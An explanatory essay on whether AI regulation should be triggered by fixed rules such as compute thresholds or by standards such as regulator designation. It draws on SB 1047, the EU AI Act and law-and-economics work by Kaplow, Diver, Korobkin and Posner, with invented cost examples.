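# Rules versus standards in deciding which AI models to regulate

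## What is a regulatory trigger, and how do rules differ from standards?

A regulatory trigger is the condition that determines whether a legal duty applies. Laws on dangerous AI need one because a few AI models might be hazardous enough to justify safety audits, but most are not. Legislators have three main options. They can set a numerical threshold in advance, usually for the amount of computation used to train a model. They can use a test of what the model can do. Or they can let a regulator decide model by model.

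This choice became a public dispute in California in 2024, when the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) described the key question as whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on "the system's actual risks". The bill used cost and computation. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would have put strict requirements on even the most basic functions if a large system performed them, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

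Newsom's point about small models was a forecast; he named none that was already dangerous, and he proposed no other trigger. He asked a group of researchers for advice, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised against using training compute alone in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They said that if legislators used it at all, it might work best as a low-cost first screen. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California's later statute, SB 53, still defines the models it covers by a compute figure. However, the statute reserves its strictest rules for developers with large revenues. Researchers disagree about compute figures too. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some defend them, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others accept them only in combination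 with a more direct measure of risk.

### The trigger and the duty

A regulatory trigger determines who must comply, and a legislature can draft it in quite a different style from the duties that follow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027 that mainly meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but the cost floor stayed in the statute. A developer could check both thresholds by calculation.

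The duties were much looser and did not specify which precautions were enough. The developer had to "take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The bill would have required developers to assess actual risks, but only for models already above the figure. Under section 22603, the developer of such a model had to assess before release whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm" (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Newsom's contrast between computation and risk is therefore a fair description of the bill's trigger, but not of the bill as a whole.

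Much of the writing on AI regulation is about how to word duties, and it is easily mistaken for writing about triggers. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start with broad principles, such as a requirement that the most advanced systems be safe and secure, and make them more specific over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are at an early stage, and that developers are better placed than regulators to devise new ones. These are good reasons for wording duties loosely, but they apply only partly to triggers, because a developer must already know that the law applies to it when it works out with a regulator what "safe" requires.

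### Training compute and kinds of model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the computer adjusts repeatedly as it runs data through the model. Most of the arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually store decimals, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

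FLOP, a count of total operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week. At that rate, reaching the figure in SB 1047 would take roughly 10,000 such chips running at full speed for a year.

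Compute appeals to legislators because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outside parties, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it. A rule based on compute must still specify what to count. After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller body of data. Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning from the total because it is usually a small addition and other firms often do it later, while a recital of the EU's AI Act includes it. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing compute regimes and found none that attaches a duty to inference, the operations a model uses each time it answers a query.

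Models also differ in breadth. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many kinds of task, while a specialised model serves one domain, such as protein design. The EU AI Act's duties for advanced models apply only to general-purpose ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in its *General FAQ*, an indicative test is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above that figure may still be too narrow to qualify if it only does a task such as speech transcription or image upscaling, two examples given by the law firm Freshfields, and a model below it may qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

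The phrase "smaller, specialized models" in the SB 1047 veto message combines two separate properties, size and specialization. A model is legally small if its training compute falls below the figure set in the law. A chatbot can be small but general, particularly if its developer made it by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model. A transcription model can be specialized and still take a great deal of compute to train. SB 1047 would have missed the small chatbot and, given enough compute, covered the transcription model. European law can cover the chatbot and miss the transcription model.

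### Rules and standards

In law and economics, a rule is a law that gets its content before people act, and a standard is a law that gets its content afterwards (Kaplow 1992, *Rules Versus Standards*). For example, if the law forbids driving above 55 miles per hour, a driver knows the limit in advance, and a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. If the law forbids driving at an excessive speed, the driver has to guess what speed a court would consider excessive on that road in that weather. The court decides this after the drive, in addition to finding out how fast the car was going.

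According to Kaplow, rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the greatest strength of rules, their clarity in advance, becomes a liability when technology changes quickly, because the expense of making a rule also slows its revision.

Timing is easy to mix up with complexity. An older example from aviation separates them. Writing in 1983, Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, imagined an official who wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training their replacements. The official could write this policy down in at least three ways:

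- Nobody may pilot a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday.
- Nobody may do so who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may do so who falls into one of a set of listed categories, laid out in tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

US aviation regulators actually adopted the age limit in 1959, and it was still in force when Diver wrote. By Kaplow's definition, the age limit and the tables are both rules because a pilot can look up the answer before taking off, although the age limit takes one line and the tables might take many pages. The ban on unreasonable risk is a standard. It is also short, but as Diver notes, deciding whether a risk is unreasonable may involve as many separate inquiries as the tables do.

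The age limit is perfectly clear but fits the policy badly. People will interpret "unreasonable risk" in widely different ways. The tables may sort safe pilots from unsafe ones quite accurately, but they are laborious to use. Diver found no easy fix. The official could keep the age limit and exempt robust older pilots, but an exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague. An exemption for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. An accurate exemption would require the same laborious tables.

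Someone who thinks a compute threshold is too crude has a reason to want a more complex trigger, but that trigger could still be a rule. To justify leaving the decision to a regulator, they would also need to argue that nobody can write down the right criteria in advance, or that doing so would cost too much.

### Overinclusive, underinclusive and presumptive rules

A trigger is overinclusive if it covers models that pose no serious hazard and underinclusive if it misses models that do. Diver's age limit for pilots has both faults, since it grounds many who are fit to fly and may let some unfit younger pilots keep flying. Raising the limit to 65 would reduce the first error and increase the second. Heim and Koessler describe the same tradeoff for compute thresholds, which may be overinclusive if set low and underinclusive if set high.

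Newsom accused SB 1047 of both errors, and a rule can make both at once. If a model's danger has little to do with the compute used to train it, no compute threshold will correctly separate dangerous models from safe ones. A standard can also go wrong, but for a different reason. The ban on unreasonable risk fits the official's aim only if the people who apply it understand "unreasonable" as the official did.

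One way to soften a rule is to make it presumptive, so that it applies unless someone shows good reason why it should not. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on the scale of the whole European market. According to the European Commission, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model reaches this threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties count from when the model reached the threshold, so the provider cannot postpone them by contesting the presumption.

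A presumption of this kind deals only with overinclusion, because the developer of a harmless large model has a strong incentive to ask for release from regulation, while the developer of a dangerous small model has no similar incentive to ask to be covered.

### Where the three triggers fall

A compute threshold is a simple rule, like the age limit. It remains a rule even if an agency can revise it, as SB 1047 allowed, as long as the agency publishes the new threshold before developers act on it.

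A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, or help a person do it. Whether it works as a rule depends on how much the law fixes beforehand. US law on children's products fully specifies its test for lead. As Bommasani and colleagues describe it, laboratories measure the lead in a toy's accessible parts, and the limit is 100 parts per million. An AI law that named the test, the conditions and the pass mark before developers trained their models would also be a rule, though a more complex one than a compute threshold. A law is closer to a standard if its only criterion is whether a model could seriously help someone build a weapon, and evaluators choose the tests and judge the results.

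Bommasani and colleagues stress that developers can estimate compute before training but can evaluate a model only once it exists. Several of SB 1047's duties, including having a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down, applied before training began, so a test of the finished model would have come too late to trigger them.

Designation, a regulator's decision that a particular model is covered whatever its size, is a standard. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex to the Act lists factors to consider, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission adds, in guidance on AI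 agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Diver thought such lists add relatively little clarity when nobody has specified how much weight each item carries, and the annex is open to the same criticism.

Designation differs from the speeding case in its timing. A court often rules on excessive speed after a crash, but a regulator can designate a model after it has been trained and before it has harmed anyone, much as a medical examiner could ground a pilot who poses an unreasonable risk without waiting for an accident. Designation is still a standard because the developer cannot know in advance whether its model will be designated. In Europe, regulators can designate only general-purpose models, so they cannot designate a model that can only design proteins, however dangerous it may be.

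## When is it cheaper to write a rule, and when a standard?

Someone has to work out which models are dangerous enough to regulate. Under a rule, the government does most of that work once, before anyone acts, whereas under a standard, each developer pays a lawyer to predict what the regulator will decide, and the regulator then has to decide. Kaplow's 1992 article sets out when each is cheaper.

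### Kaplow's cost model

The model has three stages. First, the government promulgates the law (writes and publishes it). Each actor, such as a developer with one AI model to release, then chooses what to do, with or without legal advice. Finally, officials or courts enforce the law against some of them.

A rule costs more at the first stage and a standard costs more at the other two. Five quantities describe the difference:

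- k is the extra cost of writing a rule rather than a standard.
- c is the extra cost, per actor, of legal advice under a standard.
- e is the extra cost of each enforcement proceeding under a standard.
- n is the number of actors.
- p is the chance that any one actor faces a proceeding.

Suppose that every actor takes advice under either kind of law, and that no decision settles anything for later actors. Everyone then knows what the law requires and behaves the same way under both, so only the legal costs differ. Under a standard, the actors together spend an extra nc on advice. About np of them face proceedings, which cost an extra npe. A rule is the more expensive choice only if

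k > nc + npe

Kaplow also considers actors who take no advice under either kind of law, perhaps because it costs more than they stand to gain, and who act on their best guess instead. Since they spend nothing on advice, a rule is cheaper overall only if it saves more on enforcement (npe) than the extra cost of writing it (k).

In the remaining case, actors take advice under a rule but not under a standard, where it costs more. A rule then changes what people do, because informed actors take the precautions that are worth taking and skip the rest. The benefit per actor, after paying for the advice, lies between zero and c, because an actor who gained less than zero would not buy advice under the rule, and one who gained more than c would buy it under the standard too. The total saving from a rule therefore falls between npe and nc + npe.

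That last argument assumes that advice is worth as much to society as to the actor who buys it. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, explains that this holds in the simplest case, where actors pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, and courts make no predictable errors. In other cases, actors may spend too much or too little on finding out what the law requires.

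### How many actors justify a rule?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard. Under the standard, each developer spends an extra $50,000 on advice, each proceeding costs an extra $400,000, and one developer in twenty faces a proceeding. The expected extra cost of proceedings is 0.05 × $400,000, or $20,000 per developer. With advice included, the standard costs an extra $70,000 per developer.

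With 28 developers, the standard costs an extra $1.96 million, slightly less than the rule. With 29, it costs an extra $2.03 million, so the rule is cheaper when there are 29 or more developers. If nobody takes advice, each developer adds only $20,000 to the cost of the standard, and the rule does not break even until there are 100 developers.

Now suppose there are 200 models, each from a different developer who takes advice. If one rule can sort all of them, it costs $2 million and saves $14 million. But the models might fall into 40 types of five models each. One type might design proteins and another might search for flaws in software, and the features that make a model dangerous might differ by type. If each type needs its own $2 million rule, the 40 rules cost $80 million and still save only $14 million, so a standard is far cheaper. This is also true within any one type, where a $2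 million rule saves the five developers only $350,000 between them.

The theoretical case for using standards on specialised models that are rare and varied is that writing a rule is a fixed cost, and too few developers of each kind of model would share it. This argument does not depend on officials being wiser than legislators.

Two American regulators that Diver studied fit the pattern. By the early 1980s, between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were turning 60 each year. Individual hearings for that many pilots would have been expensive, and Diver judged that even a modest saving on hearings justified keeping the fixed retirement age. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, received only about 120 applications a year in the 1970s and decided them under a loose list of factors with no stated weights, such as a proposed bank's earning prospects and the needs of its community.

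Diver thought the loose list made sense, mainly because the applications were so varied. Whether a new bank would fail, or would harm an existing one, depended on its abilities, its competitors and the local market. Staff economists had tried to build more rigorous models to predict a new bank's effects, with discouraging results. And since one office made all the decisions, it had less need of clear rules to control its staff.

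This flexibility made decisions hard for applicants to predict. The Comptroller approved 18% of applications in 1965, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Some of this variation reflected deliberate changes in policy and changes in the economy, but applicants could not have learned of those changes from the list of factors. In 1980 the Senate Banking Committee concluded that the vague criteria had exposed the process to charges of favouritism.

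### Change and precedent

Cases can also vary over time. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year but worth installing the next, after its price has fallen. Lawmakers would then have to rewrite a rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it, but not a standard that requires every precaution worth its cost.

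Frequent rewriting weakens the case for a rule even where models are alike. In the invented example, suppose 20 similar models appear each year. A rule that lasts two years covers 40 models and saves $2.8 million, which is more than it cost, but one that goes out of date after a year saves only $1.4 million, which is less. AI developers change their methods quickly, so the number of models a rule will cover before it needs revision matters more than the number that exist when it passes.

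A standard can acquire fixed content too. Korobkin imagines a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. A court decides that an apartment without heating is not habitable. If later courts treat that decision as binding, the law then contains a rule about heating but remains a standard on leaky roofs and insects.

Precedent of this kind can make a standard the better choice even for a large group of similar cases. If the 200 models in the earlier example are all alike and developers release them one at a time, with a one-in-twenty chance of a proceeding each time, the first proceeding will on average concern the twentieth model. By then developers will have spent an extra $1 million on advice, and the proceeding will add $400,000. If the decision settles the law for all later models, the standard will have cost an extra $1.4 million, against $2 million for a rule. But a decision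 thorough enough to settle the law might require as much investigation as the rule would have, in which case the standard would cost $3 million and the rule would be cheaper.

Rare models benefit much less from precedent. With only five models of a type, the chance that at least one of them faces a proceeding is about 23%, so most types would never get a decision. A regulator could help the developers of rare models by publishing its reasoning in advance. Kaplow points out that if everyone knows an official will rely on a recent government study of hazardous substances, the effect is almost the same as a rule that contains the study's results. But the regulator would still have to pay for the study, which for a rare type of model is most of the cost of writing a rule.

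### What makes a rule good?

The inequality compares a rule and a standard that would pick out the same models. Critics of compute thresholds usually think the rule would pick out the wrong ones, and the inequality does not account for that kind of error.

Diver offers three criteria for assessing a rule. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone it concerns accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without too much effort. It is congruent if it produces the results that the rulemaker wanted. Diver suggests measuring all three, at least roughly, by asking a sample of people to decide hypothetical cases under the rule. Agreement among their answers would indicate transparency, quick answers would indicate accessibility, and agreement with the rulemaker's answers would indicate congruence. A compute threshold would do well on transparency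 and fairly well on accessibility, but Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was about congruence.

An incongruent rule may still be the best one available. Airline pilots lobbied Congress for about a decade against their mandatory retirement age of 60 and won a study of its medical basis. The panel agreed that no convincing medical evidence supported that age or any other. It still recommended keeping the rule, because none of the medical or performance tests it examined could predict a pilot's decline well enough to replace age. Diver remarks that there is little point in complaining about a crude proxy until someone finds a better predictor.

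To weigh the criteria against one another, Diver converts them into four kinds of social cost, using a classification based loosely on Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Kaplow credits the same article with several of the points in the cost model. The costs come from people failing to comply, from the law covering too much or too little, from making the law, and from applying it. Diver argues that different costs dominate in different settings:

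- If people can easily hide a harmful activity, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, compliance matters most and the law should be clear and simple.
- If mistakes about who is covered are very expensive, the law should be flexible or intricate.
- If officials must decide a great many cases, the cost of applying the law matters most and the law should be clear.
- If many people with different values must agree on the wording, as in a legislature, making the law is expensive and they will tend to settle for something vague.

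The last of these means that k is partly a political cost, since it includes the effort of getting legislators to agree on a number as well as the cost of research. A legislature may choose a standard because its members cannot agree, even where a rule would be cheaper for everyone else.

Two of these headings apply to a small but dangerous model, and they conflict. The model takes few chips to train, so a developer could conceal it fairly easily, which favours a simple and transparent rule. But missing it could be disastrous, which favours a flexible or intricate law. Diver's framework shows the conflict but has no formula for resolving it.

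The cost of learning a detailed rule is less of a problem when most people can ignore the rule. Kaplow imagines complicated rules about which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous substances. Most drivers never carry such substances and will not read the rules, while those who carry them regularly will. The total cost of learning the rules may be high, but it falls on the drivers whose behaviour matters most. A detailed rule about models that design viruses might work similarly, since developers of translation software would have no reason to study it. It would still cost as much to write, so it suits hazards that a legislature can already describe.

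### What firms know and regulators do not

In Kaplow's model, a regulator can find out what the law should require by spending enough on research. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider what happens if the regulator needs to know how much it would cost firms to comply, and only the firms know.

Their main example is bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. More capital makes the banking system safer, but holding it is cheap for some banks and expensive for others. The regulator must set one requirement for all banks. To write a rule, it has to guess what share of them have low costs. Under a standard, the banks act first, knowing that a requirement is coming. Those with low costs may raise their capital at once, while those with high costs wait. The regulator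 sees how many raised it and then sets the requirement. Some banks will have guessed wrong and must pay to adjust their capital.

In one numerical example, high capital at a bank is worth 0.5 to the public. It costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1, and changing course costs 0.05. The regulator initially thinks that any share of low-cost banks is as likely as any other. The best rule it can write is to require no extra capital, which yields a net benefit of zero. A standard yields 0.076, even after the cost of wrong guesses. The regulator gains less from waiting if it starts with a better idea of the share. If it believes the share is probably near one half, the benefit of the standard falls to 0.046.

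A standard loses this advantage if changing course is expensive. Once changing course costs more than a low-cost bank would pay to comply, all the banks begin by doing the same thing, so the regulator learns nothing from them and a standard never does better than the best rule.

A single large bank creates a further problem, because it knows the regulator is watching and it can try to influence the outcome. It may deliberately keep its capital low, expecting that the regulator will not force an expensive change later. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that in this case the regulator would do better to commit to a rule first.

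This model is about how much care firms must take, so it applies more directly to duties than to triggers, but a similar problem could arise with triggers. A large developer unsure whether its model is covered might release it to millions of users before the regulator decides, so that imposing duties afterwards would be disruptive. Makers of small specialised models are less likely to constrain the regulator in this way, which favours a standard for them. However, some of them publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies, so a regulator that wants to learn from what these developers do must observe it before they publish.

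### Errors of judgement

The economic models assume that people respond sensibly to the law. Korobkin drops this assumption and finds that both rules and standards have costs missing from the models.

People tend to interpret ambiguous information in their own favour. In one set of experiments, participants who read the same description of a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing. Most drivers would presumably consider their own speed reasonable, and a developer deciding whether its own model poses an "unreasonable risk" is likely to conclude that it does not. A standard may therefore allow more dangerous behaviour, and lead to more litigation, than the economic models predict.

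People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and Korobkin notes that even well-trained and experienced decision-makers have trouble avoiding this hindsight bias. A court applying a standard after a disaster may therefore condemn precautions that were reasonable at the time. Under a rule, it only has to check whether the specified facts were present.

Rules have a different weakness in that people may take a legal limit as a guide to good behaviour. If the law bans noise above 100 decibels, a selfish neighbour will play music at 99. Korobkin suggests that a considerate neighbour may do so too, inferring from the law that 99 is acceptable. A compute threshold could likewise mislead developers who take falling below it as evidence that their model is safe.

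Korobkin also discusses how rules and standards affect private bargains, such as paying a neighbour for permission to hold a loud party. This matters little for catastrophic risks, because a developer cannot negotiate with everyone its model might harm.

Because some of these effects favor rules and others favor standards, Korobkin concludes that we can't determine from economics or psychology which is better in general. Scholars can tell lawmakers which factors to weigh, but not how much weight to give each, so lawmakers have to choose between rules and standards by applying something like a standard.

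### Harm that nobody could pay for

Kaplow's model works best where an actor who causes harm pays for it. The prospect of payment gives the actor a reason to take advice and precautions before anyone enforces the law. This incentive fails when the harm is catastrophic. Kotowski and colleagues argue that lawsuits would not adequately deter banks whose failure could damage a whole economy, because a bank that caused so much harm would be "judgment proof", meaning that it could not pay.

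Small developers are especially exposed to this problem. Suppose a company with $5 million in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can lose no more than its $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $50,000. Spending $100,000 to remove the danger would prevent $10 million of expected damage, but it would cost the company twice what it expects to lose. The company would also have little reason to pay much for advice on whether the model counted as dangerous under the law.

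This weakness is a reason to decide whether a model is covered before anyone releases it, when a regulator can still order precautions or stop the release. It is not a reason to prefer rules in general, because a rule enforced only by damages would have the same weakness, and a regulator can decide coverage before release under either a rule or a standard.

### Standards applied before release

A standard applied before release resembles a licence. Diver observes that policymakers usually write vaguer criteria for licences than for prohibitions, and thinks this is justified. A prohibition has to tell the public how to behave, whereas licensing criteria mainly help officials predict how an applicant will behave. The predictions are often about something complicated, such as a new bank's effect on a local market, so congruence matters more and transparency less. Kaplow agrees that the analysis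 changes when a decision concerns future behaviour. Because the decision then controls that behaviour directly, accuracy is more valuable and it matters less whether people know the details of the law. Hindsight bias is also less of a concern, because the model under review has not yet caused an accident.

Officials must make these predictions with less information, because they cannot wait to see how people use the model. They do know more than a legislature that wrote a rule years earlier, since the model exists and they can test it. But the record of bank licensing is not encouraging. The Senate committee found that the Comptroller's economic projections had been far off in several cases, and that the office's internal reviewers often disagreed with one another.

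Reviewing every model before release can make a standard more expensive than a rule, even for rare types of model. In the invented example, a standard was cheap for these types largely because only one developer in twenty faced a proceeding. If the regulator reviews every model, p rises from 0.05 to 1, and each developer adds $450,000 to the cost of the standard instead of $70,000. Five developers then add $2.25 million, more than the $2 million cost of a rule for their type. Across all 40 types, reviewing 200 models adds $90 million, compared with $80 million for writing 40 rules.

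So a standard that applies to every model before release can cost more than a rule, even when models are rare and varied. With these figures, the standard is cheaper if the regulator reviews fewer than seven in eight models. A regulator with the power to designate models would normally review far fewer, because it can choose which to examine.

But when the developer could not pay for the harm, review before release is the main protection. In Kaplow's inequality, p appears only as a source of expense, so a lower p always favors a standard. For a catastrophic hazard, a low p also means that most of the dangerous models reach the public unexamined. The standard is then cheap only if the regulator can tell, before paying for a full review, which few models need one.

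## How should missed hazards be weighed against needless burdens?

A regulator that cannot examine every model must rely on a cruder test, which will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Kaplow's 1992 article includes an example in which a crude law is still the better choice. The government could put the same charge on every chemical in a class that contains both harmful and harmless ones. That would be overinclusive, because users of the harmless chemicals would pay for harm they do not cause, and underinclusive, because users of the harmful ones would pay too little. Alternatively, officials could investigate each case and charge each user for the actual harm.

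Suppose, using invented figures, that half the chemicals do $100 of harm per barrel and the other half do none. A flat charge would be $50 a barrel. Under case-by-case inquiry, a firm pays either $100 a barrel or nothing. If it never learns which kind of chemical it holds, it expects to pay $50 a barrel on average, so it buys as many barrels and takes the same precautions as it would under the flat charge. The inquiries then cost money without preventing any more harm than the flat charge would.

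Kaplow adds that a complex rule may work better than both. If the government studies the chemicals first and publishes a list with a separate charge for each, a firm can look up its chemical before using it. Users of the harmful ones have a reason to take more care, and users of the harmless ones can stop paying for unnecessary precautions. The list costs more to write than a flat charge because it requires this research.

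AI developers are in the same position as these firms if they cannot tell whether their own models are dangerous. An accurate decision about a model does not prevent harm if the decision comes after the accident. However, most AI laws impose duties rather than charges, and testing a model because the law requires it can show the developer whether the model is dangerous. A flat duty to test can therefore change behaviour in a way that a flat charge cannot.

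### Conduct that is only probably harmful

Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) applies Kaplow's model to a legislature that knows how likely an action is to cause harm, but not whether it will. If nobody takes legal advice and courts act only after accidents, the number of proceedings in Kaplow's comparison becomes the expected number of accidents.

A standard is cheaper than a rule when accidents are rare. Suppose that four models in a group are hazardous, that each has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident, and that a court case costs $400,000. The expected cost of enforcing a standard is $160,000, far less than the $2 million cost of writing a rule. But this comparison includes only legal costs, so the result would be the same whether an accident broke a website or killed a million people. For a catastrophic hazard, legal costs matter far less than the better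 precautions that informed developers take under a rule.

Posner doubts that any legislature could do this calculation. It would need to know the cost of legal advice, the probability of an accident with and without that advice, and the expected harm, among other things. If it held hearings to learn all this, it would also learn what the law should require, and could write a rule. If it held narrower hearings, just to choose between a rule and a standard, it would first have to decide whether those hearings were worth their cost, then whether that decision was worth studying, and so on without end.

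In practice, according to Posner, legislatures mostly copy earlier laws. AI law seems to follow this pattern. The 10²⁶ FLOP figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, then in SB 1047 and the US AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules.

Posner also identifies a burden on people whom a law was never meant to restrain. Around 1960, the Soviet government began a press campaign against motorcycle helmets, which then came only from the West. It passed no law against them, but people began wearing them only at night to avoid being seen. Posner argues that vague standards have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because people who cannot tell what a court will punish try to look like someone a court would approve of. He concludes that a standard may be a poor choice even for rare conduct, because people will overcomply.

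Korobkin's work on self-serving judgement suggested instead that developers would consider their own models safe and do too little. Both predictions could be right, but for different developers. A large company that depends on regulators' goodwill has reason to overcomply, while someone who publishes a model anonymously has little reputation to protect and so has less reason to do so.

### When is a group of models worth covering?

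A trigger works as a classifier, so an overinclusive one raises false alarms and an underinclusive one misses hazards. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes how the economist Talbot Page analysed chemical regulation this way. He treated each substance as either carcinogenic or non-carcinogenic to show that regulators should balance the social costs of false alarms and missed hazards.

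The tradeoff between the two errors also affects the science that regulators rely on. Scientists call a substance toxic only when the chance of a false alarm is small, because later research will build on the finding. *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993), a review of a book by the philosopher Carl Cranor, reports his warning that this caution makes scientists more likely to miss a carcinogen.

A lawmaker considering whether to extend a duty to another group of models can compare the harm it would prevent with what it would cost. The duty is worth imposing if

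q × a × L > C

- q is the share of the group that is hazardous.
- a is the fraction of the harm that the duty averts.
- L is the loss to expect from a hazardous model without the duty. If a model has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of damage, L is $50 million.
- C is the cost of the duty per model, including delay and any benefits the public loses.

The group must include only the models that the change would add. Models already above a threshold may be more likely to be hazardous, so including them in the average could make an unjustified extension look worthwhile.

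Posner's objection applies here too, since nobody knows q, a or L precisely, but a lawmaker can still work out how large one of them would have to be to change the decision. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), which is about detecting money laundering, faces a similar problem because regulators' true costs are rarely observable. It therefore repeats its main results with two different ratios between the cost of a missed case and the cost of a false alarm.

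### Heavier duties need higher thresholds

The right threshold depends on the duty attached to it. In an invented example, 30 models lie above a high compute threshold, and three of them are hazardous. Lowering the threshold would add 970 models, four of them hazardous. Each hazardous model has an expected loss of $200 million.

A full safety test costs $1 million and leads to precautions that avert half the loss. In the top group, where one model in ten is hazardous, the test prevents an average of $10 million of harm per model, ten times its cost. In the lower group, where about one in 240 is hazardous, it prevents only about $412,000, less than half its cost. Suppose registering a model with the government costs $5,000 and averts just 1% of the loss, perhaps because officials can warn the developer sooner when something goes wrong. In the lower group, registration prevents about $8,200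 of harm per model, so it is worth requiring. The law should therefore use the high threshold for testing and the low one for registration.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that requiring developers to register large systems has little downside and makes it much easier for a government to monitor the field, whereas restrictions on releasing models need careful cost-benefit analysis. Heim and Koessler also argue against using a compute threshold for every requirement. They would use it to choose models for closer scrutiny, then choose safety measures based on evaluations of what those models can do.

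Setting different thresholds for different duties also makes each mistake less serious. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold divides models sharply. If the only choice is between full testing and nothing, a dangerous model just below the threshold escapes regulation entirely, but with a lower threshold for registration, the regulator would at least know the model exists.

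The National Academies chapter explains why small errors matter less when controls can vary by degree. The cost of making the best exposure limit for a chemical slightly stricter equals the health benefit, so a limit that is slightly wrong in either direction does little net harm. But the chapter cautions that this reasoning may not apply to risks such as those from biotechnology or climate change. It may not apply to AI models either, if a small error determines whether anyone examines a model that could help cause an epidemic.

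### Test everything, or screen first?

A regulator learns from registration that a model exists, but not whether it is dangerous. Suppose the lawmaker wants to find the four hazardous models among the extra 970. If full tests are always accurate, testing all 970 would find all four for $970 million, or about $243 million per hazardous model.

A cheap screen changes the calculation. Suppose it costs $5,000 per model, catches three of the four hazardous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

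1. Screening all 970 models costs $4.85 million.
2. The screen flags three hazardous models and about 48 of the 966 harmless ones.
3. Full tests of these 51 or so models cost about $51 million.

The total is about $56 million, or $19 million for each hazard found. The regulator misses one dangerous model. To be sure of finding it, the regulator would have to test every model, which would cost about $914 million more.

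The same inequality shows why the fourth hazard is so expensive to find. The screen clears about 919 models, only one of which is hazardous. Testing them all would cost $919 million, less about $5 million saved by not screening. The average of $243 million per hazard hides this because it spreads the cost of finding the hardest case over all four.

Which policy is better depends on how much harm each discovery prevents. Suppose again that the precautions avert half the expected loss, and ignore their cost, which falls on only three or four models. Consider three hazards:

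- Each model has a 10% chance of enabling a cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage, the amount that SB 1047 used to define a critical harm. Finding one prevents an expected loss of $25 million.
- Each model has a 1% chance of helping to cause an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. To put a price on this, one can borrow the figure of $8.8 million per death that Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, use in a study of chemical testing. Finding one model prevents an expected loss of $440 million.
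- The chance of the same epidemic is 5%. Finding one prevents an expected loss of $2.2 billion.

| Expected loss prevented per model found | Net benefit of testing all 970 | Net benefit of screening first |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | −$870 million | $19 million |
| $440 million | $790 million | $1,264 million |
| $2.2 billion | $7,830 million | $6,544 million |

Full testing wastes money in the cyberattack case but is the better policy when the chance of an epidemic is 5%. At 1%, full testing would meet the criterion for covering a group, but screening would do more good, so a lawmaker who compared full testing only with doing nothing would choose the wrong policy.

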